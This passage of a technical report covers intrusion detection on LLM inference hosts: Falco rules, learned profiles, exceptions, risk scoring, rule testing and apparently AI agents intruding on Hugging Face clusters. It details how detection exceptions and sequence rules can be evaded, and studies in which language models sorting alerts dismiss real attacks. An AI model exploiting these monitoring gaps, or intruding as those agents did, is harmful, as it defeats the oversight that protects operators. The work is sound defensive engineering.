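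Most inference hosts also have GPUs, but Digregorio and colleagues measured RE-MOAT's overhead on a laptop that ran the models only on its CPU. Tracing added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds, depending on the framework and phase. During inference, the overhead depended little on model size because calculations on the CPU make no system calls. A GPU server also has to communicate with its driver through system calls. The published PyTorch loading list allows no access to GPU devices, so it would need new entries, and the overhead would have to be measured again. Digregorio and colleagues say a live version should replace their tracing method, which interrupts the program at each system call, with one that adds less overhead, such as eBPF.

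False-positive rates per file also need to be converted into alarms per day. If each of the company's 200 hosts loads a model once a day, DynaHug's rate for text generation would produce about one false alarm every ten days, but its rate for text classification would produce nearly three a day. These estimates cover only loading and assume that the profile works as well on the company's hosts as it did in the researchers' container.

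One advantage of a live monitor over a controlled run is that it can keep running after a model loads and record malicious activity whenever it happens. A controlled run lasts seconds or minutes, so it can miss code that needs a particular input or acts later. ModelShield scanned 145,000 models and found 41 malicious ones, 19 of which acted during inference rather than loading.

In *syslrn*, Sanvito, Siracusano and colleagues (2022) tested a learned profile on a running OpenStack service, which manages virtual machines, although they were looking for failures rather than intrusions. During training, their system recorded how the number of processes and connections changed with the number of requests. Creating one virtual machine normally started two processes of a certain kind, creating three started six, and a failed creation left only one. Of 152 measurements, the system kept the 26 that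 rose steadily with the workload, then collected them with eight small eBPF probes.

In tests with deliberately introduced faults, the system found 98% of failures with a specificity of 99%. An inference team could likewise judge counts against the workload, since a busy server may legitimately make more connections than an idle one. But a failed request changes the expected number of processes, while an intruder may add a single process unrelated to requests. A specificity of 99% would also be too low for a large fleet, because 200 hosts would produce about 96 false alarms a day if the monitor made one decision per host every half hour.

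### First-seen rules and container profiles

A first-seen rule is the simplest learned profile in common use. It stores combinations of values, such as a parent program and its child, and alerts when a new combination appears. Elastic's rule for unusual children of web servers works this way, and so did Datadog's retired rule for Kubernetes tokens.

The choice of values in the combination affects how many alerts the rule raises. If the company includes the container's identifier, every replacement container starts with an empty history, and its normal programs all look new. If it uses the image name, the parent and the child, all 200 hosts share one history, so an upgrade that introduces a new compiler raises one alert instead of 200. But the rule also raises only one alert if an intruder runs the same new program on several hosts, so an analyst who closes that alert too quickly may not get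 another.

The length of the history matters too. Suppose the rule keeps 14 days of history and a server has a cold start about once a month. The compiler will have dropped out of the history by the next cold start, and the rule will raise the same false alarm again. A longer history prevents this, but then a program that an intruder ran months ago still counts as familiar.

Kubescape, an open-source security tool for Kubernetes, builds an application profile during a learning period by recording the programs that a container starts, the files it opens and the system calls it makes. Afterwards, its rules can alert on activity outside the profile, such as an unexpected program. The profile is a learned allowlist, and a person can read it and remove entries that shouldn't be there.

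On an inference host, a profile of this kind works better for program starts than for file access or system calls. After loading, vLLM should start few programs or none, so the list of allowed programs can be short and an unexpected program is informative. File access varies much more because temporary names and cache paths change. System calls alone are a poor basis for alerts because a normal server already uses most of the calls that an intruder needs to read files and make connections.

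### The training period

A learned profile covers only what happened during the learning period. If the monitor started after the server did, the profile lacks the start-up activity, and the next restart will raise alerts. If the server had a warm start, the profile lacks the compilers that run during a cold start.

Lengthening the training period is a slow way to capture rare events. Suppose a legitimate maintenance script runs at random times, on average once every 30 days. The chance that it doesn't run during a training period of T days is e^(−T/30), which is 97% for one day, 37% for 30 days and 5% for 90 days. If all 200 hosts contribute to one profile and run the script independently, a single day of training is enough to record it several times. Pooling helps much less with upgrades, which usually reach all the hosts together.

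The company can trigger some normal events itself instead of waiting for them to happen. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour in two ways, by deliberately exercising a program's functions and by tracing it in real use. On a test host, the company could perform a cold start and a warm start, crash a worker, load an adapter and send a request that contains an image address. Tracing production as well would reveal normal activity that nobody had thought to test.

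Real use may include an intruder's activity. If the miner in Microsoft's Kestra case had been running while a monitor was learning, the profile would have treated the miner and its connection to the mining pool as normal. Popularity doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, either. From the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models, Nambiar and colleagues removed two that existing scans had flagged as malicious before training DynaHug. Any malicious model that the scans had missed would have stayed in the training data.

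Training a profile on a newly built test host keeps the activity of an intruder in production out of the profile, but not the activity of malicious code already in the image. Reviewing the profile is a better protection if it is short enough to read. An analyst can examine RE-MOAT's 27 entries in a few days and ask what each one would allow an attacker to do, but nobody can review a boundary around hundreds of system-call counts in this way.

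### Drift after an upgrade

An upgrade can make a profile out of date. The records of Forrest and colleagues applied to one version and configuration. Digregorio and colleagues, however, used the same allowlists for PyTorch 2.5.1 and 2.9.1, and for two versions of Keras. One likely reason is that the allowlists have broader entries. A rule that allows reading anything in the Python environment still covers files that a new version adds or renames, which a list of exact files would miss.

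A profile for an inference host needs some broad entries. FlashInfer's cache path contains its version number, so an exact path would cause false alarms after each upgrade. A pattern that accepts any version avoids them, but it also accepts a directory that an intruder has named to look like a new version. An entry for the program `/usr/bin/ninja` is less likely to need changing, and it allows much less than the pattern does.

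The company could instead let the monitor relearn its profile automatically after every upgrade. This would keep false alarms low, but the new profile would include whatever the new release does, even if it is malicious. In October's malicious LiteLLM release, `sitecustomize.py` started a background process that stole credentials every hour. A monitor that learned its profile from that version would have treated the theft as normal.

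Comparing the new profile with the old one before accepting it might have exposed the change if the profile kept enough detail. A list of program names might have looked the same, because the gateway already used Python. A list of command lines could have shown the new background process, and a list of exact files would have included `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. A single entry for the whole Python environment would have hidden both files.

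## How can a team cut false alarms without missing intrusions?

A team with a noisy rule can add an exception, require several suspicious events before alerting, rank the alerts, or change the host so that the harmless activity triggering the rule stops. An exception misses any intrusion that resembles the activity it exempts, and a rule that requires several events misses an intruder who skips one of them. Ranking keeps every alert, but nobody reads those too far down the list. Changing the host need not reduce detection, because it removes the harmless activity, but it takes the most engineering work.

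### Exempting a process tree or a single command

The broadest shell rule described earlier alerts on any shell in an inference container, including the ones ninja starts when FlashInfer compiles its kernels. The quickest way to silence it is to exempt everything below vLLM:

```yaml
and not proc.acmdline contains "vllm serve"
```

A narrower exception reuses the earlier `flashinfer_build_shell` macro, which matches only FlashInfer's compiler calls, and adds a start-up period:

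```yaml
and not (flashinfer_build_shell
  and container.duration < 3600000000000)
```

Both exceptions stop the alarms from FlashInfer's compiler calls on a cold start. Suppose an outsider does to vLLM what the attackers did to the LiteLLM gateway in Microsoft's case. The server starts a shell, which runs Python code that reads the environment variables, downloads a miner into a temporary directory and runs it. All these processes descend from `vllm serve`, so the rule never alerts with the first exception. With the second, it alerts on the first shell, because the parent isn't ninja and the command doesn't call a compiler.

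Elastic likewise advises against trusting the whole process tree of an AI program. It suggests using process ancestry and the host's role to reduce alerts from specific noisy activity, such as repeated package installations on build machines.

Even well-chosen exceptions make rules miss some attacks they would otherwise catch. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 26 types of attack. One set of rules raised 4,310 false alarms a day and found 69% of attacks. With exceptions learned from a period of harmless activity, the same rules raised 62 false alarms a day and found 60%. For most teams that would be a good trade, but the simulation recorded every log perfectly, and the rules had been tuned with some of the attacks in view.

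Exceptions also tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Some are presumably still needed, but it's unclear how many, because the study examined the rules and not the machines that run them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran offer a plausible explanation: people review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exception removes the alerts that would have prompted a review. One rule had an exception for the whole Windows program directory, with a comment that users should replace it with the exact applications they use. The exception had gone unchanged for three and a half years.

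Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest reviewing first the exceptions that are broad and that a program without special rights could satisfy. These made up 12% of the file-path entries they classified. They would leave alone the 18% that name a specific file in a protected directory. They also propose a review date for each exception. The invented company could record one in the rule file, with an owner and a reason:

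```yaml
# owner: inference platform team
# reason: FlashInfer 0.6.12 compiles kernels on a cold start
# expires: 2027-03-01, or at the next FlashInfer upgrade
```

Falco ignores comments, so a script in the company's release process has to check the date and notify the owner. The owner can then run a cold start without the exception on a test host and delete it if no alarm appears. If the exception expired automatically on that date, the false alarms could return across the fleet.

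### One event or several?

Suppose a rule on credential reads catches 90% of thefts and raises 40 false alarms a day across a company's 200 hosts. The company then changes the rule to alert only if the process that read the credentials goes on to connect to an address the host has never contacted. If 1% of the false alarms and 70% of the detected thefts meet this condition, false alarms fall to 0.4 a day, or about three a week, but the rule catches only 63% of thefts (0.9 × 0.7).

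The second condition helps only if harmless reads rarely meet it. A server that reads its Hub token at start-up normally does so to connect to the Hub. If the condition were any outside connection, perhaps 90% of harmless reads would meet it. The rule would still raise 36 false alarms a day, and it would miss every theft not followed by a connection.

Each additional step in a sequence rule lowers recall. If a rule with 90% recall gained three extra steps, each occurring independently in 70% of thefts, its recall would fall to 0.9 × 0.7³, or 31%. The rule can also miss a theft because the monitor dropped one of the events. Falco tests each event separately, so the company would have to combine events in its central alert store.

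Ali and Case disagree with Elastic about when one event is enough to raise an alert. ModelShield ignores a read of a sensitive file unless a harmful step follows, so it missed a malicious model that only read a file. Elastic advises keeping alerts on for single outcomes such as credential collection, because sequences of events are "easier to evade than durable single-outcome signals". Elastic still uses sequences, and gives no measurements to support the comparison.

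Their different uses explain much of the disagreement. ModelShield opens unknown models on a test machine that doesn't need real credentials, so a read with no further activity does no damage. A tool that screens whole model hubs also can't flag every incidental read by a framework. On a live host, the credentials are real, and the monitor may not record what happens after the read. A rule that also required a new connection or a child process would have missed the first thefts at Hugging Face.

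A team can set a separate alert rule for each credential. A single read of the Kubernetes token should raise an alert, because most inference containers never need it. If the server downloads its own model, it may read the Hub token in normal operation, so that rule needs either an exact exception for the expected read or a second event before it raises an alert.

Canale's simulation supports parts of both positions. Rules that tested one event at a time detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Combining weak signals detected 62% of attacks with 30 false alarms a day. However, the single-event rules detected 90% of attacks on running containers, the group closest to the intrusions discussed here. Following links between users, machines and programs raised the share detected from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several layers of the system, but only from 63%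 to 66% for attacks confined to one layer.

### Risk scores and grouping

A team can also keep the single-event rules but send analysts only the hosts with the most worrying combination of matches. In one of Canale's designs, each match has a score s for its seriousness, and f is the number of times a day that its rule fires. The match gets the weight

w = s / (1 + f/10)

and raises the risk score of the host from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

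Suppose a compiler rule and a credential rule both score 0.8, and each match counts for less if its rule fires often. The compiler rule fires 40 times a day, so each match has a weight of 0.8/5, or 0.16. The credential rule almost never fires, so its matches have a weight of nearly 0.8. One match of each gives a host a risk of 1 − 0.84 × 0.2, or 0.83, which is above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7. Two compiler matches give only 0.29. This formula produced 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 for a milder discount on frequent rules, at the same recall.

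The discount works badly when an intruder does something that healthy hosts are also doing often. In the simulation, recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5% when the fleet also ran 300 new harmless programs a day. On the invented fleet, an upgrade that made all 200 hosts run a compiler on the same day would cut the weight of a compiler match from 0.16 to about 0.03, including for matches caused by an intruder.

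The score also has to fade over time, or old harmless matches pile up. Canale halved it every six hours. The system raised 9.7 false alarms a day with a half-life of one hour, compared with 120 at 24 hours. But fast fading hides slow intrusions, such as the one against RAGFlow, which took several days. After three days, a six-hour half-life leaves 1/4,096 of the original score.

Grouping alerts by host lets an analyst see an intruder's shell, credential read and download in one case. It helps less with an upgrade, which creates a case for each of the 200 hosts. For upgrade alarms, the company should group by rule and image version, but keep a separate case for any host that also has another kind of alert.

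Some rules rank alerts by process ancestry. Elastic (2026) assigns a risk score of 99 out of 100 to most alerts from its endpoint monitor if the process descends from a listed AI program. On a developer's laptop, this picks out a few alerts from many. Ollama is on the list, so on a host that only runs Ollama, nearly every alert about its child processes would score 99, and the score would not help an analyst decide which to read first.

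Ranking also gets harder as a fleet grows, because the same analysts have more harmless alerts to review. When Canale increased the simulated people and traffic tenfold, one system went from finding 62% of attacks to finding 32%, with false alarms limited to ten a day.

### Sorting alerts with a language model

A language model can sort alerts by reading each one together with the surrounding events and deciding whether an analyst needs to see it. Hugging Face credits this sorting with exposing the July 2026 intrusion, but its account doesn't include how many alerts the model processed or how many real ones it dismissed. According to noze, the intruding agents' last recorded action was on 13 July, two days after they first read files on a worker. The sorting didn't expose the intrusion in time to stop the agents from reaching several clusters.

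Published tests of this kind of sorting give very different results. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was 98% accurate on 100 alerts and 97.1% accurate on another 35. Only five of those 35 were real attacks, and GPT-5 identified four of them, which is compatible with a recall of anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. The model received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding logs. The researchers compared five common designs for this work, including a single short pass, repeated searches and a vote among three runs. Under every design, the model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. It often treated an empty search as a reason to dismiss an alert, although it might have searched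 in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own decision could make results worse, and in one design the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed on 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were real attacks.

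This test was easier than the task an inference team faces. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that forwarded only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, without using a language model. On an inference host, one compiler rule may match both a healthy start and an intrusion, so the rule's name would not distinguish the two. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying the failures on these same alerts.

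Canale tested the newer Gemini 4 on alerts from the simulated network. The model removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also removed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the rules had detected. Canale then sent high-risk alerts and rare, severe ones straight to analysts, and let the model close the others only if it called them benign with at least 90% confidence.

| Test | Model | Real attacks dismissed | False alarms passed on |
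|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, 100 alerts | GPT-5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same test, 35 alerts | GPT-5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 30 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five designs | GPT-4.1 | 91 of 225 | About 1 of 1,022 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 225 | About 12 of 1,022 |
| Canale, model sees every alert | Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 | 3.3 a day, down from 32.7 |
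| Canale, limited model | Gemini 4 | 0 of 25, then 4 of 23 | 5.8 a day, down from 17.8 |

The table counts individual alerts for the first two studies and whole attacks for Canale. The limited model's first result covers only the 25 attacks whose outcome depended on it. Another 102 attacks reached analysts regardless of its output. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In a second set of simulations, it missed four of 23 attacks. Much of the protection against missed attacks therefore came from the limits and the overlapping alerts.

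A model's stated confidence isn't always useful for setting such limits. Canale's fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 90% with every answer because their training examples did. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) instead describes a separate component that estimates how likely a verdict is to be correct.

Experienced analysts also make mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), they recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. An imperfect model could still improve on them, but a team has to measure missed attacks as well as time saved. Elastic, a vendor, advertises that its own security team cut the time to sort an alert from 30 minutes to under three, but that figure doesn't cover missed attacks.

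The invented company could first let a model summarise and reorder alerts, but not close any. If it later lets the model close alerts, it could limit this to one well-understood group, such as compiler alerts during a planned upgrade, and have an analyst check a random sample. It should also test whether the model accepts real attack commands as input. When Hugging Face sent its attack logs to hosted commercial models for investigation, the providers' safety filters blocked them, and Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

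### Removing the harmless activity

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that rule writers rarely have the authority to remove the activity that causes false alarms. A company that builds its own inference image can remove it if its security team can persuade the image's maintainers. Four changes would remove most of the activity that complicated the earlier rules.

**A team can download the model in a separate container.** This short-lived container holds the Hub token, connects to the Hub and writes the large model files, so a simple rule can alert on any connection from the server to the Hub. But the server has to wait for the full download, and administrators can no longer load an adapter directly from the Hub. The download container also needs its own rules because it holds the token.

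A team can compile in advance by having a build job perform a cold start on the same type of GPU and save the caches for the production hosts. A compiler running on a production host is then strong evidence that something has changed. The team has to repeat the build for each GPU type and each upgrade, so three GPU types and two upgrades a month would mean six builds a month.

**Removing shells and compilers from the image** makes a rule on shells very simple, because a healthy container has none to start. But if the caches are incomplete, a server without a compiler may not start, as one vLLM user found. The company would also have to replace its launcher and health-check scripts. Kubernetes can check the server's health with a web request, which starts no process in the container. Engineers could no longer open bash in the container and would need a temporary debugging container. Python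 has to stay because vLLM runs on it, so an intruder could still run Python code.

**Mounting the image, models and caches read-only** leaves the server only a few places to write, such as a temporary directory and shared memory, so a rule on file writes needs few exceptions. The company has to find every directory the server needs to write to, because missing one can stop the server from starting. Falco's "Drop and execute" rule doesn't cover mounted volumes, which may now be the only writable places, so the company also needs a rule for programs that run from them.

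A team can simplify network access in the same way. Elastic recommends blocking the metadata service for containers that process untrusted data, and according to noze, Hugging Face blocked it for all pods after the intrusion. Any attempt to reach the service should then trigger an alert, which works only if the monitor records failed connections. A server that relied on the service for cloud keys will need another way to get them.

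After these changes, the company could replace its shell rule and one-hour rule with a single one:

```yaml
condition: >
  spawned_process and container
  and container.image.repository in (inference_images)
  and not server_start
```

Here `server_start` matches only the exact command that starts vLLM and the Python processes that vLLM then launches for its engine and workers. The rule needs no exceptions for compilers or scripts. It also needs no grace period at start-up, so it would cover the server's first minutes too.

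The fleet also produces far fewer events that could cause false alarms. Health-check shells accounted for 288,000 of its previous 400,000 daily process starts. If the server on each of the 200 hosts now starts once a day and needs ten processes, the total falls to 2,000. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, that would mean 0.2 false alarms a day instead of 40. A vLLM release that started one new helper program could still trigger the rule on every host in an afternoon.

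## How are rules tested, and how are they kept working as the software changes?

The company can find such a helper program before it reaches production by running the new vLLM release on a test host with the rule switched on. This test shows whether the rule stays silent while the server behaves normally. A second test, a harmless imitation of the attack, shows whether the rule fires. Every rule needs both tests, because a rule that can never match anything would pass the first.

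Two of Falco's own rules had this problem until May 2026. They are meant to detect exploits of known flaws in sudo and Polkit, two Linux components, that let an ordinary user gain root access. According to Falco's notes for version 0.44, the corrected rules "now actually fire". The old versions checked the user ID of the new process. But sudo and the Polkit program run as root no matter who starts them, so the ID had apparently changed to root by the time Falco tested the event. The corrected rules check the ID of the user who originally logged in, which stays the same.

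### Harmless imitations of an attack

The Falco project publishes *event-generator* (2024), a program for testing its rules. The `run` command carries out suspicious actions, and the `test` command does the same and checks whether a running copy of Falco raises the expected alerts. The project recommends running the program in Docker because some actions change files in system directories such as `/bin` and `/etc`.

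A simulated attack has to match the real one in every detail that the rule checks. For example, to test Falco's rule about trusted programs, the event generator starts a copy of itself under the name of a web server, `httpd`. It waits six seconds so that the process no longer counts as new, then reads a sensitive file. If Falco raises an alert, the rule works for a process called `httpd`, but the rule still doesn't cover vLLM.

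A slightly later copy of the documentation, in Ecosyste.ms' *falcosecurity/event-generator*, lists 66 actions for system-call rules. By default, the program runs only the actions for Falco's most established rules. Those rules don't include the sudo and Polkit rules, so a default run would have skipped the actions listed for both. No action is listed for "Terminal shell in container", but an engineer can test that rule by opening a session with `kubectl exec`.

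Since version 0.13, released alongside Falco 0.44, the event generator has also had commands for tests that a team writes itself. Each test is a YAML file that lists steps, such as opening a file or starting a chain of processes, and names the rule that should fire. According to an earlier Falco account, the tool can run the steps inside a new container, which is necessary for testing rules that apply only to containers.

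The company could test the shell rule with a small vLLM plugin, installed only in a test image. vLLM loads plugins into its worker processes, so the plugin can wait for a set time and then run `sh -c "echo rule-test"` from inside the real server. A test that instead starts the shell from a stand-in process with `vllm serve` in its command line would keep passing even if a new vLLM release changed the real server's command line.

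Red Canary's Atomic Red Team is a broader public library of short tests, sorted by the ATT&CK technique each one imitates. It suits general Linux rules, such as one about scheduled tasks. To test a rule about process ancestry, the team still has to start the action from the right parent process.

### Synthetic and recorded events

Some tools create the event without carrying out the action. Elastic's unfinished tool Geneve reads a rule's query and generates events that should match it. It skipped 73 of the 718 rules in its test set because it didn't support their type or query language.

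Geneve generates its test events from a rule's query, so it can find a query that the software fails to run properly, but not one written to match the wrong events. For example, a generated "open" event for Linux should trigger Elastic's sensitive-file rule, although real Linux hosts don't send such events.

Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes sending synthetic events into a live central system, with a label marking them as simulated and a number identifying the test. This checks that the central system processes events and runs its rules, but it can't reveal a monitor that has stopped working, because the events never pass through a host.

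Rules can be tested on events recorded from a real machine. When a rule fires, Falco 0.42 and later can record system calls to a file, for five seconds by default. CNCF's *Falco links real-time detection with forensic-level analysis in the cloud native stack* (2025) presents these recordings as a way to investigate alerts, but they are also useful for testing because Falco can read a recording in place of live events. Falco Playground, a web tool from Falco, checks a rule's syntax and tests the rule against a recording.

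A collection of these recordings is a biased test set, since it contains only activity around an alert. It can show that a new exception removes a known false alarm. It is much less likely to contain an attack that every existing rule missed, or the normal activity that a broader rule would match. The company therefore also needs recordings of complete server starts, which it can make on a test host with a rule like this:

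```yaml
- rule: Record a server start
  desc: Save system calls while vLLM starts on a test host
  condition: >
    spawned_process and container
    and proc.cmdline startswith "python3 /opt/launch.py"
  output: Recording a server start | command=%proc.cmdline
  priority: INFO
  capture: true
  capture_duration: 1200000
```

The duration is in milliseconds, so Falco records for 20 minutes. Since version 0.44, an operator can also limit the size of each file. If the recording reaches the limit before compilation finishes, the test will miss part of the start, but Falco logs this.

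These files can contain secrets. Falco can record the environment variables that a program starts with (one of its rules searches them for proxy settings), so a recording of vLLM starting up may include the Hub token. Falco saves the files under `/tmp` by default. The company should record with a token that it can revoke afterwards, and move the files somewhere better protected.

Testing a rule on past events is easier when the monitor stores all its events centrally. LimaCharlie, a security platform, lets a team run a draft rule over past events from one machine or a whole organisation. A sample command in its documentation covers 14 days. Splunk publishes recorded attack data for testing the rules in its public collection.

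### A test plan for the shell rule

The plan below covers the company's shell rule and its one-hour rule for any new program under vLLM in the process tree. It also covers the shell rule's exceptions for the launcher's scripts and FlashInfer's compiler calls. "Driver" means Nvidia's GPU driver.

| Test | What should happen | Shell rule | One-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with empty caches | Ninja starts shells, which run nvcc | None | None |
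| Start with full caches | No compiler runs | None | None |
| Model swap after two hours | The server reads new weights | None | None, unless Triton has to compile |
| Adapter load after two hours | The server reads a small file, perhaps from the Hub | None | None, unless Triton has to compile |
| Crash, then a new container | The whole start repeats | None | None |
| Crash, then a restart in the old container | The launcher starts vLLM again | None | **Alert** |
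| vLLM upgrade | The server compiles again, perhaps with new paths | None | None |
| Driver upgrade | The installer runs on the host; new containers start | None | None |
| Imitation attack during start-up | A vLLM worker starts a shell | **Alert** | None |
| Imitation attack after two hours | A vLLM worker starts a shell | **Alert** | **Alert** |

When a test raises no alert, the tester has to confirm that the expected activity took place. If someone forgot to empty the caches, Ninja never runs, and the first test passes without testing the exception for it. The tester can check this in a log of all process starts, which should show shells below Ninja in the first test and none in the second.

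The alert after a crash is a known false alarm. The company could accept it, because repeated crashes may come from an attacker's failed exploit. Or it could make the launcher exit when vLLM fails, so that Kubernetes replaces the container and the hour starts again.

A driver upgrade may also set off other rules. Some clusters install the driver from a privileged container, which loads a kernel module. Loading the module can match Falco's default rule "Linux Kernel Module Injection Detected" unless the team has added the container's image to the rule's list of exceptions.

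Running each test once finds faults that occur every time, but it can't measure a rare false alarm.

Near-miss cases check that each exception is as narrow as its author intended. Most of the cases below change one detail of an action that the shell rule allows, and the last two change one detail of the imitation attack.

| Case | Changed detail | Shell rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ninja's shell runs nvcc for FlashInfer | None (allowed) | None |
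| vLLM's engine starts the same shell command | Parent | **Alert** |
| Ninja's shell runs `echo` | Command | **Alert** |
| Ninja's shell runs nvcc on files outside FlashInfer's cache | Path | **Alert** |
| The launcher runs `/opt/health.sh` | None (allowed) | None |
| The launcher runs `/opt/test.sh` | Script | **Alert** |
| vLLM runs `/opt/health.sh` | Parent | **Alert** |
| A `kubectl exec` session starts the test shell | Ancestry | None, but the terminal rule alerts |
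| A vLLM worker starts Python instead of a shell | Program | None, but the one-hour rule alerts later |

If the second case raises no alert, the exception is ignoring the parent process. If the third raises none, the exception is allowing anything that Ninja runs. The company can keep the cases in the same repository as the rule and run them automatically after every edit, which also helps catch a careless change to a new exception that breaks an old one.

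### From a draft to all 200 hosts

Even when a rule passes every test, production may include activity that nobody thought to test. The company can therefore release the rule in five stages, each affecting more people or machines than the last.

| Stage | What to measure | How long to wait | When to withdraw the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Errors and warnings | Minutes | Any error or unexplained warning |
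| Replay of past events | Matches on imitations and on normal starts | About a day | A missed imitation or an unexplained match |
| Silent running on all hosts | False alarms by cause; processor use; dropped events | Three weeks, including a vLLM upgrade | A frequent cause with no narrow exception; more dropped events |
| Alerts to staff from ten hosts | Time to explain an alert; response to an imitation | Two weeks | Staff cannot tell what an alert means |
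| Alerts to staff from all hosts | False alarms by cause; daily test events | For as long as the rule runs | Five unrelated false alarms in a week |

Since version 0.44, Falco rejects a rule with an unknown top-level field. Earlier versions ignored the field, so a misspelling could go unnoticed. This check doesn't catch logical mistakes in a valid rule. For example, version 0.44 also added a way to compare one value with a list, and Falco's notes include a warning about the condition `proc.name != anyof (sshd, sudo)`. The condition is true for every program, because any name differs from at least one of the two, so a rule meant to exclude both programs needs `allof` instead.

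During silent running, every host runs the rule, but the central alert store hides the matches from the analysts on duty. The rule's author should read the matches each day, since one could be a real intrusion. Dropped events also need watching, because a new rule can make Falco trace more system calls.

The trial needs at least three weeks without a false alarm to support the target of one a week across the fleet, by the rule of three. If one false alarm occurs and the team doesn't change the rule, the trial needs almost five weeks in total by the same calculation. It also has to include at least one vLLM upgrade, however long that takes.

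Ten hosts are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Two weeks on ten hosts is 140 host-days, and even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be about four a day across the fleet. This stage instead tests whether staff can use the alerts. The company should choose hosts with different GPUs, models and download methods. It can also trigger an imitation attack without telling the analysts on duty, to see whether anyone recognises it.

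The limit of five in the last stage comes from the same target. If unrelated false alarms occur at random and average one a week, five or more will occur in the same week only about once in five years. The company should count causes rather than alarms, because this estimate assumes that the alarms are unrelated.

Withdrawing a rule should normally mean restoring its last working version, so that the hosts keep some protection. CNCF's *Managing threat intelligence in Falco* (2024) explains that falcoctl, Falco's management tool, can do this quickly, for example when Falco Talon, which responds to alerts, blocks a legitimate process by mistake. If an alert can stop a process automatically, one serious mistake is enough reason to restore the earlier version.

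Rules that come from outside the company need the same stages. Falco can be set at installation to update published rules automatically, which would put an untested change on every host at once. The company should fix the version and choose when to update, but it should not go years without updating, because the Falco project guarantees only that the newest rules work with the newest release of the monitor. Official instructions can also be out of date. The sample command on Falco's page of default rules specifies major version 3 of the main rule set, while Falco 0.44 comes with version 5.1.0.

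### Why a working rule stops working

A software change that stops a rule's exception from matching causes false alarms, so someone investigates. If the change instead stops the main condition from matching, the rule raises no alerts, which looks the same as a period without intrusions.

| Change | Part of the shell rule affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer moves its cache | Exception | False alarms on cold starts |
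| A new image puts Ninja in another directory | Exception | False alarms on cold starts |
| The company launches vLLM as a Python module | Condition: `vllm serve` | Silence |
| The company renames its inference image | Condition: image list | Silence |
| The monitor loses the event for a parent process | Either | False alarms or silence |

Upgrading the monitor can have the same effects. Since Falco 0.42, released on 22 October 2025, a condition containing `evt.dir='>'`, which used to select the start of a system call, matches nothing (Falco, 2025). Falco prints a warning but still loads the rule, so a company with such a rule would have lost its protection on the day of the upgrade unless someone read the log.

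The Falco fields that mark a container's health checks have also stopped working, because the container plugin that came with version 0.44 no longer implements them. The related fields for Kubernetes's own liveness and readiness checks had been broken, with no error message, for more than six years on containerd and CRI-O, two programs that run containers for Kubernetes. No official rule used these fields, so the official rules were unaffected. The invented company identifies its health check by parent and path, so its exception would still work after the upgrade.

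Test tools break as well. The event generator's `test` command used to collect alerts through Falco's gRPC output, which Falco deprecated in version 0.43 and removed in 0.44. A team that upgraded Falco but kept the old event generator could no longer run its tests.

Rules also accumulate exceptions. Falco's "Run shell untrusted" now has 20 exclusion clauses, one of which contains a long list of program names. The notes for version 0.44 list another exception, for a PostgreSQL database tool, and no removals from this rule. This fits the pattern that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found in SigmaHQ's rules. Their study shows what maintainers changed, but not why a company switches a whole rule off. The invented company should record its reason each time it switches a rule off, so that it can later check whether the problem still exists.

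A rule's description can also become outdated. The description of Falco's rule about eBPF programs includes advice to "remove the direction filter" to record whether a call succeeded. The rule's condition no longer contains such a filter, and Falco no longer passes along the event the description refers to.

A recent update date doesn't mean that anyone has tested a rule on a host like the team's own. Elastic created its sensitive-file rule on 4 December 2025 and last updated it on 25 September 2026, but the rule still had the same gaps on Linux inference hosts. The published file doesn't list the edits made between those dates. It refers to version 2026.08 of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so at least some of the recent work probably concerned labels.

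### Falco's maturity levels

Falco labels each published rule by how ready it is for general use. The labels reflect the project's judgement of how robust and relevant a rule is, not a measured false-positive rate. "Run shell untrusted" has the highest label, even though the project notes in the rule's description that it can be noisy.

| Level | Meaning | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
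| Stable | Included in the standard installation | 25 | 25 |
| Incubating | Needs separate installation and often customisation | 31 | 31 |
| Sandbox | Experimental; the project is still assessing its usefulness | 30 | 37 |
| Deprecated | Kept as an example; the project no longer maintains it | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **97** |

The definitions of the last two levels come from Falco's *Rules adoption management maturity framework* (2023). The 2025 counts come from an overview by Falco, and the 2026 counts from Falco's list of default rules. All seven additions are sandbox rules, including one for shells started by web servers and one for known cryptocurrency miners. The stable and incubating groups contain the same rules in both years, so no rule moved up or down a level, although the conditions of some rules in those groups changed.

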